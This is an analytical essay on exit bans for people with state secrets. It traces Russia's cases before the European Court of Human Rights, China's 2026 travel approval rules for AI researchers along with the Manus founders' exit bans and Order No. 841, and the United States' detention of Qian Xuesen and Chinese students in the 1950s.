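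Bartik resigned on 20 August 1996, a day after the new law took effect. Early the next year his father, who lived in Germany, fell ill, and Bartik applied for a travel passport. The passport office followed Raduga's recommendation and, in a one-sentence decision, refused to issue him one until 2001. The interagency commission upheld the refusal without giving reasons. The Moscow City Court asked other design enterprises whether some of the information he had seen was still sensitive, but got no answer. It relied instead on Raduga's own head of security, who testified that the bureau's documents were still top secret. By the time the ban expired in August 2001, Bartik had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years. He received a passport that October and moved to the United States.

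Russia argued before the European Court that the ban was only temporary and that Bartik, a team leader, had kept workbooks containing top-secret information until the week before he resigned. Bartik replied that he had seen almost nothing secret since 1989 and that the Russian courts had simply taken his former employer's word.

Although Bartik's last undertaking did not mention travel, the Court accepted that the ban had a basis in law and that national security was a permitted aim. But it found that the ban was not necessary. Bartik had handed back all his classified papers, and Russia did not dispute that he wanted to visit his father. Since the law restricted every trip, whatever its purpose or length, the Russian courts had asked only whether the information was still sensitive, and had not considered whether a milder measure would be enough.

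Russia had also failed to explain how keeping Bartik in the country protected state secrets. When the Soviet state banned travel, it also censored letters and forbade unsupervised contact with foreigners. Russia had since dropped both of those other restrictions, so a person who wanted to betray a secret could do so without leaving. The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 and awarded Bartik 3,000 euros for distress.

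### Soltysyak and Berkovich

Russia had a stronger case in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2011). Sergey Soltysyak was an army officer at Baikonur, the space launch site Russia rents in Kazakhstan, and had access to rocket test results. He had accepted a travel restriction in his contract, and Russia said he had received a 20 per cent pay rise in return. Russia also argued that foreign intelligence services or terrorists might get hold of what he knew, and that it could not easily protect him abroad.

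The Court dismissed the risk of abduction as "mere conjecture", because nobody had assessed the danger to Soltysyak himself. His military status and his signature made no difference, since neither helped the ban protect secrets. By then Russia was the only Council of Europe member that still stopped people from making private trips because of secrets they had once known. The Court therefore required a "particularly compelling justification", and Russia did not provide one. It also held that people did not have to go to the interagency commission before complaining to Strasbourg, because they were not parties to the commission's proceedings.

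In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights combined the complaints of ten people, most of them former army officers or former Federal Security Service (FSB) staff. Several had travelled freely while they still had access to secrets. Gennadiy Berkovich's employer, a bureau that designed air defence weapons, sent him to France, China and Greece. After he resigned in 2004, officials refused him a passport until 2009. A Moscow court explained that the earlier trips had required him personally and that the bureau could not have sent anyone who knew less.

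Igor Boldyrev visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times while he was an army officer. When he retired, officials stopped him from going. The Moscow City Court held that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". His mother died in November 2009, and he could not attend the funeral.

Russia again said that it was protecting the applicants from danger abroad. The Court called this "disingenuous", because the danger should have been greatest while they were still handling current secrets. A better argument would have been that a serving officer may be less likely than a pensioner to sell a secret, because he has a career to lose and his superiors know his itinerary. Russia did not argue this, and would have needed evidence about the particular pensioner.

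The Court also rejected Russia's argument that the applicants had accepted the restriction in return for higher pay. It said that they had signed standard contracts whose terms they could not influence, and that the extra pay was for handling secrets and stopped when they left their jobs. It added that consent could not, in any case, justify a ban that did not serve its aim. This reasoning matters for any scheme that relies on employment contracts.

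### The Court's argument

The reasoning in the three judgments can be set out in five steps:

1. The ban is meant to stop people who know state secrets from disclosing them to foreigners.
2. A restriction on leaving is necessary only if it can achieve its aim.
3. People who know secrets can disclose them without travelling, because the state no longer censors their letters or forbids them to meet foreigners.
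4. So a ban on private trips does not protect the secrets.
5. So an automatic ban on private trips is not necessary, and it violates the right to leave.

The weakest step is from the third to the fourth. A travel ban can still help protect secrets when there are other ways to pass them on, because a foreign intelligence service can question a visitor for days without Russian counter-intelligence watching, and someone who has emigrated no longer has to fear a Russian prison. In *Bartik* the Court wrote that the need for the ban had become "less obvious", and in the next sentence that the ban failed to protect secrets, which is a much stronger claim.

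The Court did not need the stronger claim to decide these cases, because the state has to justify a restriction and Russia never showed that travel added to the risk. The argument also assumes a fairly open society. A government that brought back censorship and banned contact with foreigners could say that its exit bans worked again, but those measures would violate several other rights. And the argument is about information, which is easier to send by letter or email than an engineer's skill is.

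It is unclear whether the Court objected only to automatic bans or to any ban based on knowledge of secrets. It criticised Russia for not assessing individual risk, which suggests that it might accept a short ban based on evidence about one person and open to proper court review. But in *Berkovich* it also said, without qualification, that banning private travel by people who have had access to state secrets violates the Convention. If secrets can leak without travel, an individual ban, like a general one, cannot reliably prevent leaks.

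A ban on an individual would be easiest to defend if the authorities had good reason to think that person was about to meet a foreign intelligence service. Even then, the government would have to explain why surveillance or prosecution would not be enough.

The judgments also leave open whether states may restrict emigration by people who knew secrets. When the Court compared national laws in 2011, it noted that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine temporarily restricted permanent emigration by such people, though not their private trips. It did not say whether those laws were compatible with the right to leave. The Court treated limits on particular destinations differently. When Russia pointed out that the Netherlands barred its soldiers and intelligence staff from visiting certain countries, including Iran, the Court replied that keeping people away from war zones may be a sensible precaution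 and is not comparable to a ban on leaving the country.

### What Russia changed

In June 2012, in a case brought by one of the *Berkovich* applicants, Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the law but ruled that past access to secrets could not be the only reason for a ban. Officials also had to consider what the person had seen, whether it was still sensitive, and why he or she wanted to travel. The European Court found in 2018 that Russian courts had continued to check only whether the formal requirements for a ban were met.

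In October 2019 the Russian Federation (2019) sent the Council of Europe an action plan on *Berkovich*. The government had paid the compensation, circulated translations of the judgment and reminded courts to look at the facts of each case. Guidelines from December 2012 told officials to consider the likely damage from disclosure, the person's character, the destination and humanitarian reasons for the trip. A commission that heard complaints granted 40 of the 116 it received in 2018, up from 29 of 104 in 2017. Changes to the law were still under discussion.

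Russia also reported that refusals on secrecy grounds equalled about 0.02 per cent of travel passports. It issued some five million passports in 2018, so that is roughly 1,000 people. The *Berkovich* applicants had claimed that the restrictions affected hundreds of thousands of people. Both figures could be about right, because many people who know they are banned presumably never apply.

A success rate of one in three suggests that some officials weighed individual circumstances. Three later applicants described the system as still arbitrary. Aleksey Sedykh, a prison officer, was given a one-year travel ban when he retired in 2018. He asked for a waiver to visit a sick uncle in Finland, and his superiors responded with a five-year ban, according to his account in *Sedykh v. Russia* (2020), a European Court of Human Rights case. He said that the secrets he knew concerned crime prevention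 and prison management and were of no use to a foreign spy. A Russian court suggested that his uncle could visit him instead.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Popov v. Russia* (2020) concerns a retired police officer whose former department confirmed in 2017 that he was free to travel. In May 2018, British immigration officers at Gatwick took his passport because Russia had listed it with Interpol as lost or stolen. After returning to Moscow, he learned that officials had restricted his travel several times, first in July 2016, before telling him he could travel. The interagency commission later recommended that the police consider letting him visit a heart clinic in Munich, but they apparently did not act on this. The third applicant, in *Baranov v. Russia* (2020), was a former FSB officer whom the service had barred from leaving until 2021. The Court put all three complaints to the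 Russian government in 2020.

The Council of Europe was still supervising Russia's response when Russia stopped being a member on 16 March 2022, after invading Ukraine. The Convention stopped binding Russia six months later. The European Court of Human Rights still rules on earlier events, and its country profile lists 156 judgments concerning Russia in 2025. A Russian who receives an exit ban today cannot challenge it there but can still complain to the Human Rights Committee.

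### Current practice

Since 2022 Russia has extended the restrictions to more people and enforced them more strictly. Officials were the first to notice the change. The Moscow Times (2023) described near-total travel bans that seemed to have no legal basis and were stricter for those who worked closer to the president. The Kremlin's spokesman denied that such a ban existed. The Moscow Times (2024), citing Reuters, reported that the government had formally adopted the ban in mid-2023 and introduced similar restrictions for people with access to secrets across the ministries.

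Parliament also changed the law. Meduza's *State Duma considers banning Russians with access to state secrets from travel* (2023) describes a bill that allowed travel bans on lawyers in cases involving state secrets and denied security clearances to people with property or bank accounts abroad. It made exceptions for medical treatment and the death of a close relative, which might have let Boldyrev attend his mother's funeral, but not necessarily visit her while she was ill. The changes for lawyers took effect in February 2024. According to The New Times' *Lawyers working on cases involving state secrets have been restricted from leaving* (2025), the justice ministry was summoning some lawyers who had read top-secret files, telling them they could not leave and asking for their passports. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Fired FSB Agents From Traveling Abroad* describes another law, which imposed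 a five-year ban on dismissed FSB staff, whereas earlier rules had restricted former staff only if they had known secrets.

Since December 2023, anyone under a travel ban has had to surrender their passport within five days of being notified, according to Asia-Plus' *Russians banned from travelling abroad have to hand over foreign passports* (2023). In May 2024, President Putin ordered people with access to secrets to notify the FSB and the foreign intelligence service at least 30 days before any trip abroad, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB* (2024). Russia uses this requirement alongside exit bans.

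People who ignore a ban can face prosecution. Petr Orlov's *State Secrets Beyond Work* (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes the case of a woman who had worked for many years at a defence plant in Yekaterinburg. When she left the job in February 2025, a commission barred her from going abroad until 29 January 2030, and she signed an acknowledgement of the ban. While on holiday in Sochi, she tried to visit nearby Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia that many Russians visit without a travel passport, but border guards stopped her at the crossing. A court convicted her of attempting to leave Russia illegally and fined her 25,000 roubles, less than the usual minimum, partly because of her age and health.

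She had never challenged the ban, so the court did not have to decide whether the ban protected anything. A lawyer told Orlov that people under a ban can get permission for a short trip in exceptional circumstances, such as urgent treatment or a relative's death, if they apply before they travel. The lawyer also said that Russia does not publish how many people it bars from leaving because of secrets, and that those barred include staff of research institutes and design bureaus with defence contracts.

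## China's travel controls on AI researchers and founders

In 2026 some AI researchers in China learned that they needed official permission to go abroad. The government has not published this requirement, whereas Russia publishes the law behind its travel bans, including whom it covers and how long a ban may last. News reports often confuse the Chinese requirement with two other measures. One is the exit bans that officials imposed on two founders of the AI company Manus while examining its sale to an American buyer. The other is State Council Order No. 841, a published regulation that now lets ministries stop citizens who have broken export rules from leaving the country.

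The measures differ in whether the rule is public and whether the person must have done something wrong. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so the Article 12 test does not bind it and is used here only as a standard for comparison.

### Travel approval for AI staff

China has long restricted private foreign travel by senior officials and executives of state companies who see confidential information. In 2023 it tightened limits on civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Most other citizens can travel freely. According to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), China has also held academics' passports for years, but the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies are new.

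In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek, whose models had just unsettled its American competitors, was holding some employees' passports. This is more restrictive than the officials' advice, which people could in principle ignore, because employees cannot travel abroad without their passports.

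Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) described a more official restriction, under which government agencies had begun to require some staff at private companies, including DeepSeek and the e-commerce group Alibaba, to get approval before going abroad. The agencies chose people who did advanced AI work and whom they considered strategically important. On that description, a 26-year-old who knows how to train a leading model might need permission while the head of marketing did not. But Nusca notes that the exact criteria are unclear, so seniority may also count.

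According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, companies were also asking top researchers to hand over their passports. The article dates the start of the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026, a year after the first reports about passports there. The government may have taken over a practice the company had already started, but this is a guess.

Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the requirement now extended to families. Its story, carried by The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), said that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed Beijing's approval even for short trips. Agencies had recently begun informing those affected, who included prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies. Officials planned to add more names over time.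 According to a summary of the story by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), two of the sources said that agencies had told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips. It was unclear whether the rule applied to every family.

These reports all rely on anonymous sources. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) relayed the May report but noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Much of the later coverage retells the same two Bloomberg stories, so the number of headlines adds little evidence. The basic claim is still probably true, though the details deserve less confidence. China has restricted state employees' travel for years, and the reported controls extend that practice to private companies. The earlier reports about passports also came from a different newsroom.

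Nobody has published the number of people who need approval, and it could be a few dozen or several thousand. It is also unclear which agency decides, how often it refuses, and what happens to a researcher who leaves without asking. The requirement works much like a duty to give notice if officials approve nearly every trip within a few days, but it is close to an exit ban if they refuse most requests.

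### Whether travel approval could pass the Article 12 test

An unpublished requirement fails the first step of the test, which is that a restriction must be based on precise law. A researcher cannot check whether the requirement applies to them, argue that it should not apply, or find out when it will end.

Officials could cite Article 12(5) of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, which allows State Council departments to stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the new rules for the Chinese firm Han Kun, treat that clause as the existing legal basis for exit restrictions. But a power to stop a particular person from leaving differs from a standing duty to ask permission. The clause is also about as vague as the Turkmen provision in *Ruzimatov*.

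According to Bloomberg, the stated purpose of the controls is to keep critical know-how and information from reaching the United States. National security is a permitted reason to restrict the right to leave, but retaining good engineers for the benefit of Chinese industry is not. The two aims are hard to tell apart when China selects people by their strategic value, because the researchers who know the most sensitive methods are usually also the ones foreign companies most want to hire.

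The European Court objected to Russia's bans on the ground that people can disclose secrets without travelling. That objection is weaker in China, which censors and monitors communications far more than Russia did then, so a trip abroad may add more to the risk of disclosure.

If Beijing worries that researchers will take jobs abroad, restricting work abroad would address that directly and still let them attend a conference in Vancouver. Beijing could reasonably reply that it cannot enforce such a restriction against someone who has already settled in California, so only a check before departure works. But it would still have to show why a particular researcher is likely to stay abroad, and a list based on the importance of people's work does not show that.

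Requiring relatives to get approval is much harder to defend. An executive's young child, for example, doesn't know any training methods to disclose. The requirement makes more sense as a way to ensure that the executive comes home, because people are less likely to defect if their families are still in China. Soviet officials at least claimed that Naum Meiman's wife had become a security risk herself. Under the Article 12 test, each relative has a separate right to leave, so the state would have to justify restricting each person's trip.

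Song and Guan write, about public officials, that failing to get an employer's approval or to return a passport for safekeeping is generally an internal matter, whereas a formal exit ban requires a decision by a competent authority, which immigration officers then enforce. An engineer with a passport and no formal ban should therefore, in theory, be able to cross the border, but this distinction is much less useful to an engineer whose company is holding the passport. If officials asked the company to keep it, the state has restricted the right to leave without issuing a decision that the engineer could appeal.

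### The exit bans on the Manus founders

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022, released the product in March 2025 and moved its headquarters and team to Singapore that July. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and said that the start-up would close its operations in China. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese officials announced a review and noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

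Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, were living in Singapore when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned them to a meeting in Beijing in March 2026. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

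On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta replied that it had complied fully with the law. Undoing the purchase was awkward because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and the earlier investors had been paid. Those investors then bought the company back. According to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), the Chinese technology group Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HongShan were among the shareholders who paid Meta $2 billion, and Manus became independent again on 1 September under its original founders.

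Both founders are now free to travel, according to insiders cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). Xiao's movements support this. He had recently travelled between China and Singapore, and was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus released a new version of its product. In October the company announced it had raised more than $500 million at a $4 billion valuation. Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports that by early December Manus had over 100 employees in Singapore and Xiao was still chief executive.

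These bans are more like ordinary exit bans during an investigation than Russia's bans on people who knew secrets. Gordon writes that Beijing routinely bars people it may investigate from leaving. Pending proceedings can justify such a ban, and the founders waited months, compared with seven years in *González del Río*. None of the reports suggests that either man knew a state secret.

The timing raises doubts about whether the investigation was the only reason for the bans. The commission had decided to block the purchase by 27 April, but the bans continued into August. Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, citing the Financial Times, reported that month that China planned to lift them. Regulators had told Manus that its business would not suffer once it separated from Meta, and Xiao had told staff that he expected to return to Singapore soon.

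The bans probably also served as leverage. Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and its buyer was American, so Chinese officials had limited power over either company, but they had much more over two founders who had come to Beijing. An insider told Lianhe Zaobao that regulators had achieved their goal of stopping the deal, that Chinese capital now dominated Manus's ownership, and that the case could guide the handling of other Chinese multinationals.

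China could argue that a foreign takeover of sensitive technology threatens national security and that Xiao and Ji were needed to reverse it. Under the Article 12 test, it would have to explain why they could not have helped from Singapore, or been allowed to leave after giving a financial guarantee that they would return for questioning. It would also have to identify the law that allowed the bans. If it kept the founders in China mainly to put pressure on Meta and the shareholders, the restriction would be very hard to justify, because it would have limited two people's freedom to influence others.

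The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) notes in its summary of Bloomberg's reporting that there is no evidence that Meta's purchase of Manus directly led to the restrictions on AI staff and their families. The reports about DeepSeek employees' passports came months before Meta announced the purchase. Some accounts still treat the Manus affair as the cause of the travel approval requirement, and Bloomberg wrote that the purchase had increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent, according to InternetUA.

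### Order No. 841

On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation of 19 articles on leaving and entering the country. It took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. Article 4 contains three grounds on which the authorities may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave:

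| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after return to China |
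| A breach of export control, technology import and export, or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

The technology ground is the loosest. It requires only that a breach "may endanger" security, whereas the ground for acts abroad requires actual endangerment. The words "or other regulations" leave open which rules count. The technology ground also has no time limit, as Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation*. The odd result is that a citizen who commits a crime against national security while abroad faces a ban of at most three years under Article 4, but an engineer who exports software without a licence could face one with no end date.

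It is also unclear who has to establish the breach. Immigration authorities can impose an exit ban for document fraud only after the person has served a penalty. The technology ground does not require a conviction, a fine or any other earlier finding, so the ministry seeking the ban can apparently decide that a breach has occurred. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a newspaper report republished by ChinaTechNews, describes the targets as people "suspected" of violations, but the regulation refers to citizens who have violated the rules.

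Article 4 still requires a breach. Song and Guan conclude that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the order does not create a new system of exit approval. This is the clearest difference from the travel approval Bloomberg described, which reportedly applies to people because their work is important. Article 4 should not affect a DeepSeek researcher who has followed every rule, but that researcher may still need permission to visit Japan.

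Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it and how to challenge the decision. The authority need not do so if this could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. When immigration officers enforce a ban, they tell the person only what the deciding authority's notice allows.

The duty to give written reasons is a real improvement on silence, and it would have helped Rashid Ruzimatov's family in Turkmenistan. But the exception to this duty could easily cover most technology cases, since the ministry imposes the ban because it sees a threat to technological security. An engineer might then learn of the ban at the airport and not be told why, which would make the right to challenge it of little use.

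Order No. 841 comes closer to passing the Article 12 test than travel approval does, because the public can read it and it focuses on what a person has done. That focus also makes it better than Russia's law, which restricts people who have broken no rule. But the order's wording is vague, it sets no time limit, and Articles 4 and 6 state no duty to review a long ban. "Industrial security" may also include protecting Chinese companies from competition, which is not a permitted aim.

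Necessity would depend on the case. States can already punish export violations, so an exit ban has to achieve something that punishment does not. It might if an engineer had illegally sent part of a chip design abroad and was about to follow it with the rest. A ban would be much harder to justify for an engineer who had forgotten to file a form and wanted to go on holiday.

News reports from the day the order took effect name no one whom a ministry had stopped under the technology ground. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said outsiders would learn how China applies the rules only once there were cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Some cases may never become public, because officials can rely on the exception in Article 6 and the people affected may be afraid to speak.

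### The draft list of AI technologies

The number of people at risk under Article 4 depends partly on how many technologies China controls. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

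Exit bans do not appear in AsiaOne's account of the draft, but the draft could make them easier to impose. If the final list includes a method for training agents, an engineer who transfers the method to a colleague in Singapore without a licence would breach the export rules, though the same transfer might have been legal before the list. The commerce ministry could then use Article 4 to stop the engineer from leaving China if it decided that the transfer might endanger technological security.

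ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Failing to register could presumably already count as a breach too, although the ministry would still have to argue that the failure might endanger security.

The hardest cases will concern what people say rather than what they send. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access or even conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They also recommend particular care when a core team moves abroad, an employee joins a foreign competitor, or a change of ownership takes technology overseas. Manus moved its core team abroad in 2025, and its sale to Meta raised the question of whether a change of ownership would take technology overseas. Under the exemption for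 public material, a researcher could safely present a published paper in Vancouver, but answering a question afterwards about an unpublished training method might be an unlicensed export.

Export rules that let officials act only after a breach are less intrusive than a rule that stops people from travelling abroad in case they commit one. But the difference shrinks as the list of controlled technologies grows. If researchers need a licence for ordinary technical conversation with foreigners, many may break the rules without meaning to, and officials can choose which of them to stop.

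### Beijing's reasons and the critics

Beijing presents Order No. 841 as a general reform of border rules. *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the order's aims as standardizing the rules, protecting travellers' lawful rights, and safeguarding sovereignty, security and development interests. It mentions safety warnings for tourists but not technology, and refers to exit bans only as "restrictive measures" that the regulation refines. According to Song and Guan, officials told a press briefing that the main purposes were the safety of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners and the regulation of visa agents.

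Many people in China were alarmed all the same. Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident, said panic set in only when social media filled with warnings about 15 September. The week before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, said the rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). This assurance is consistent with the text of Article 4, but it does not help AI researchers who have obeyed the law and still need travel approval, because that requirement does not come from the order.

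China's older travel restrictions covered officials, state executives and some academics. Bloomberg observed that many of the country's best AI specialists built their careers after ChatGPT appeared, at large technology companies or private start-ups. A government that considered state engineers' knowledge sensitive would have little reason to treat a DeepSeek engineer's knowledge differently because DeepSeek is a private company. This reasoning explains why China extended the controls to private-sector researchers, but it doesn't show that the older controls were justified.

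Chong objects to Order No. 841. He thinks it gives officials wide powers because they can define security and crime vaguely and adjust the definitions. He cites the detention of Min Zin, an American political analyst, as a sign that restrictions on leaving could be broad and arbitrary. The example has limited relevance to AI researchers because China detained Min Zin in June, before the order existed, and Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens. Chong's point about vague definitions is stronger, and the order's text supports it.

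Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, said the order would "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis and give enforcement agencies more discretion. Taiwan's government has an interest in warning its citizens about China, which regards them as Chinese. Shen may be right about some exit bans. If officials again wanted to hold founders during a dispute over a foreign sale, they could look for a breach of technology export rules and cite Article 4. But the order does not legalize the approval lists, because it does not empower officials to make law-abiding people ask permission for every trip.

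A digital rights bulletin by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) focused on travel approval, which the group saw as a new level of control over private industry. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore was more neutral about Order No. 841 and read it as a message that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas. If the purpose is deterrence, vague wording may suit Beijing, since people who are unsure what is forbidden tend to avoid more than the rules require. The Article 12 test requires precise rules partly for that reason.

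### Recruitment, conferences and early emigration

Controls meant to keep experts in China could also lead some of them to leave. A young researcher who expects to need travel approval after becoming important has a reason to emigrate before then. A Chinese researcher in California has a similar reason to turn down a job in Hangzhou, particularly if the controls would also cover a spouse and children. Bloomberg predicted that the policy would have a chilling effect on the technology sector and force ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving.

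That forecast is plausible, but testing it against actual departures would require separating the effect of travel controls from the effects of pay, American visa policy and access to advanced chips. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, a research centre, told Lianhe Zaobao in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent. He may be right about most people, but a government can use both incentives and restrictions, and restrictions may work on the few hundred people it most wants to keep.

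Manus's experience is some evidence against a general collapse in recruitment. After the company released its new product in September, Xiao said it had received more than a thousand CVs in a day. In October it advertised 17 positions, all in Beijing. Evidently many people were willing to work for a company whose chief executive had recently been unable to leave the country. But applicants for ordinary jobs may not expect to become important enough to need approval to travel, so the CVs are weak evidence about the choices of leading researchers.

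Conference attendance would be a poor measure of China's travel controls, because American policy also affects it. In late March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, briefly refused submissions from Chinese companies under US sanctions. Chinese organizations called for a boycott, and the organizers reversed the decision and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. Chinese researchers absent from such a conference might have lacked Beijing's permission or a visa, or might have decided not to go.

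Founders have the most direct reason to change their behaviour. Manus's founders, Xiao and Ji, moved their company abroad, answered a summons to Beijing and could not leave for months. Another founder in Singapore may decide not to answer such a summons. Gordon suggests that Chinese entrepreneurs may start their companies overseas, since a company that moves later risks scrutiny from Beijing when it seeks a buyer or a stock market listing. If they do, the exit bans will have encouraged the early departures that travel approval is supposed to prevent.

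## The United States: from withheld passports to rules on work abroad

China's travel controls on AI researchers have an American precedent. From 1950 to 1955 the United States refused to let Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, return to China, because officials thought his knowledge would help its new Communist government. In the same years the State Department refused passports to American scientists whose politics it distrusted. The Supreme Court later limited that power, and the government now relies mainly on restrictions on work abroad.

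### Qian Xuesen

Qian (Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents) came to the United States as a student in 1935. He was on the founding team of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*. Near the end of the Second World War, he toured Europe with his mentor, Theodore von Kármán, to assess British, French and German work on rockets (Krige, 2018, *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer*).

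In June 1950 the Army withdrew Qian's security clearance, alleging that he was a Communist. When he prepared to leave for China, the authorities searched his luggage. The Christian Science Monitor's *The forgotten 'spy' case of a rocket scientist* reports that they found a scrapbook of clippings about nuclear espionage and papers they considered classified, including Qian's own. Experts disagreed about the papers' value, and a later examination found nothing classified.

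On 23 August officials told Qian he must not leave. Immigration officers arrested him on 7 September and released him about two weeks later on $15,000 bail. These dates come from China's envoy, who gave them to his American counterpart, U. Alexis Johnson, in Geneva five years later. According to the State Department's *Telegram 354 from Geneva*, Johnson called most of the account past history and did not dispute the dates.

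The immigration service then held a hearing and found that Qian had been a Communist, which made him deportable. The main evidence was his association with convicted Communists and the testimony of two Los Angeles police officers, who said they had seen his name on a 1938 membership list. From 1951 he was under an order to leave the country and also under an order not to leave it, because officials wanted to keep him for his expertise in rockets. He also needed permission to leave Los Angeles County.

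The power to stop Qian from leaving dated from wartime. The Passport Control Act of 1918, which Congress amended in 1941, let the president control the departure of foreigners, and President Roosevelt imposed controls by proclamation in November 1941. More detailed regulations on departing foreigners followed in June 1951. The first order against Qian came ten months earlier, so it presumably rested on the wartime rules. President Truman revoked the proclamation only in January 1953, and he kept in force the orders already issued under it.

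### The Chinese students

The 1951 regulations affected many people less prominent than Qian. About 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States when the Communists took power in 1949. Wang (2010), in *Transnational Science during the Cold War*, recounts that the State Department at first wanted them to go home and spread American influence. Several hundred went, some after China entered the Korean War against American troops.

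The government changed its policy in the autumn of 1951. Twenty-one Chinese students sailed for China on the *President Cleveland* on 20 September. When the ship reached Honolulu, officials stopped nine of them from reboarding and sent them back to the mainland. One was Xie Jialin, who had just finished a doctorate in particle physics at Stanford. The immigration service gave the nine a letter threatening fines of $5,000 or up to five years in prison if they tried to leave. Many other students of science, technology, agriculture and medicine soon received similar letters.

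The United States Delegation to the Geneva Conference defended the policy in *Peking story (American prisoners in China)*, a press statement of 29 May 1954. It said that 434 Chinese students had applied to leave since 1951, and that the government had let 314 go and temporarily refused the other 120 for security reasons. A history published by the Wilson Center puts the number refused higher, at roughly 175 scientists and students. The delegation also said that the government had detained none of the Chinese in the country, and that those it had refused had complete freedom of movement and only had to report their address and occupation every three months. This was untrue of Qian, whom officials had arrested and confined to one county.

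It was also misleading about people under the ordinary orders. The Harvard Crimson's *The Paper Curtain* (1954) describes Huang, a Harvard chemist whose wife was abroad. Because Huang could not leave the country, the State Department expected his wife to stay with him after her studies and refused her a student visa. She could have come under an immigration quota if Huang had become a permanent resident, and immigration officials approved his application. But he had to sign the final form in Montreal, and the order against him did not allow even a few hours in Canada.

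In August 1954 a group of students appealed to President Eisenhower. They wrote that they had committed no crime, that their training had involved no secrets, and that the government was holding them only because they had acquired technical skills. The Human Rights Committee later condemned exit bans imposed merely because a person holds state secrets. Most of these students held no secrets, so they posed even less of a security threat than the people covered by such bans.

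### How diplomacy ended the ban

By then the students had become part of a negotiation for the release of about 40 American civilians, as well as captured airmen, held in China. In June 1954 the Secretary of State asked the Attorney General to start releasing students whose departure the Defense Department did not oppose. According to the State Department telegram *Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, Defense had so far found only one person it could not let go, Qian, who no longer wished to leave.

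Whether or not Qian had ever changed his mind about returning to China, he wanted to go by 15 June 1955, when he wrote to a senior Chinese official asking for help. China freed 11 American airmen on 31 July, the day before ambassadors from the two countries opened talks in Geneva. The State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* dates the end of the order against Qian to 3 August. On 8 August the Chinese envoy raised Qian's case at length, and Johnson replied that Qian could go if he wanted to. Qian sailed from Los Angeles on 17 September.

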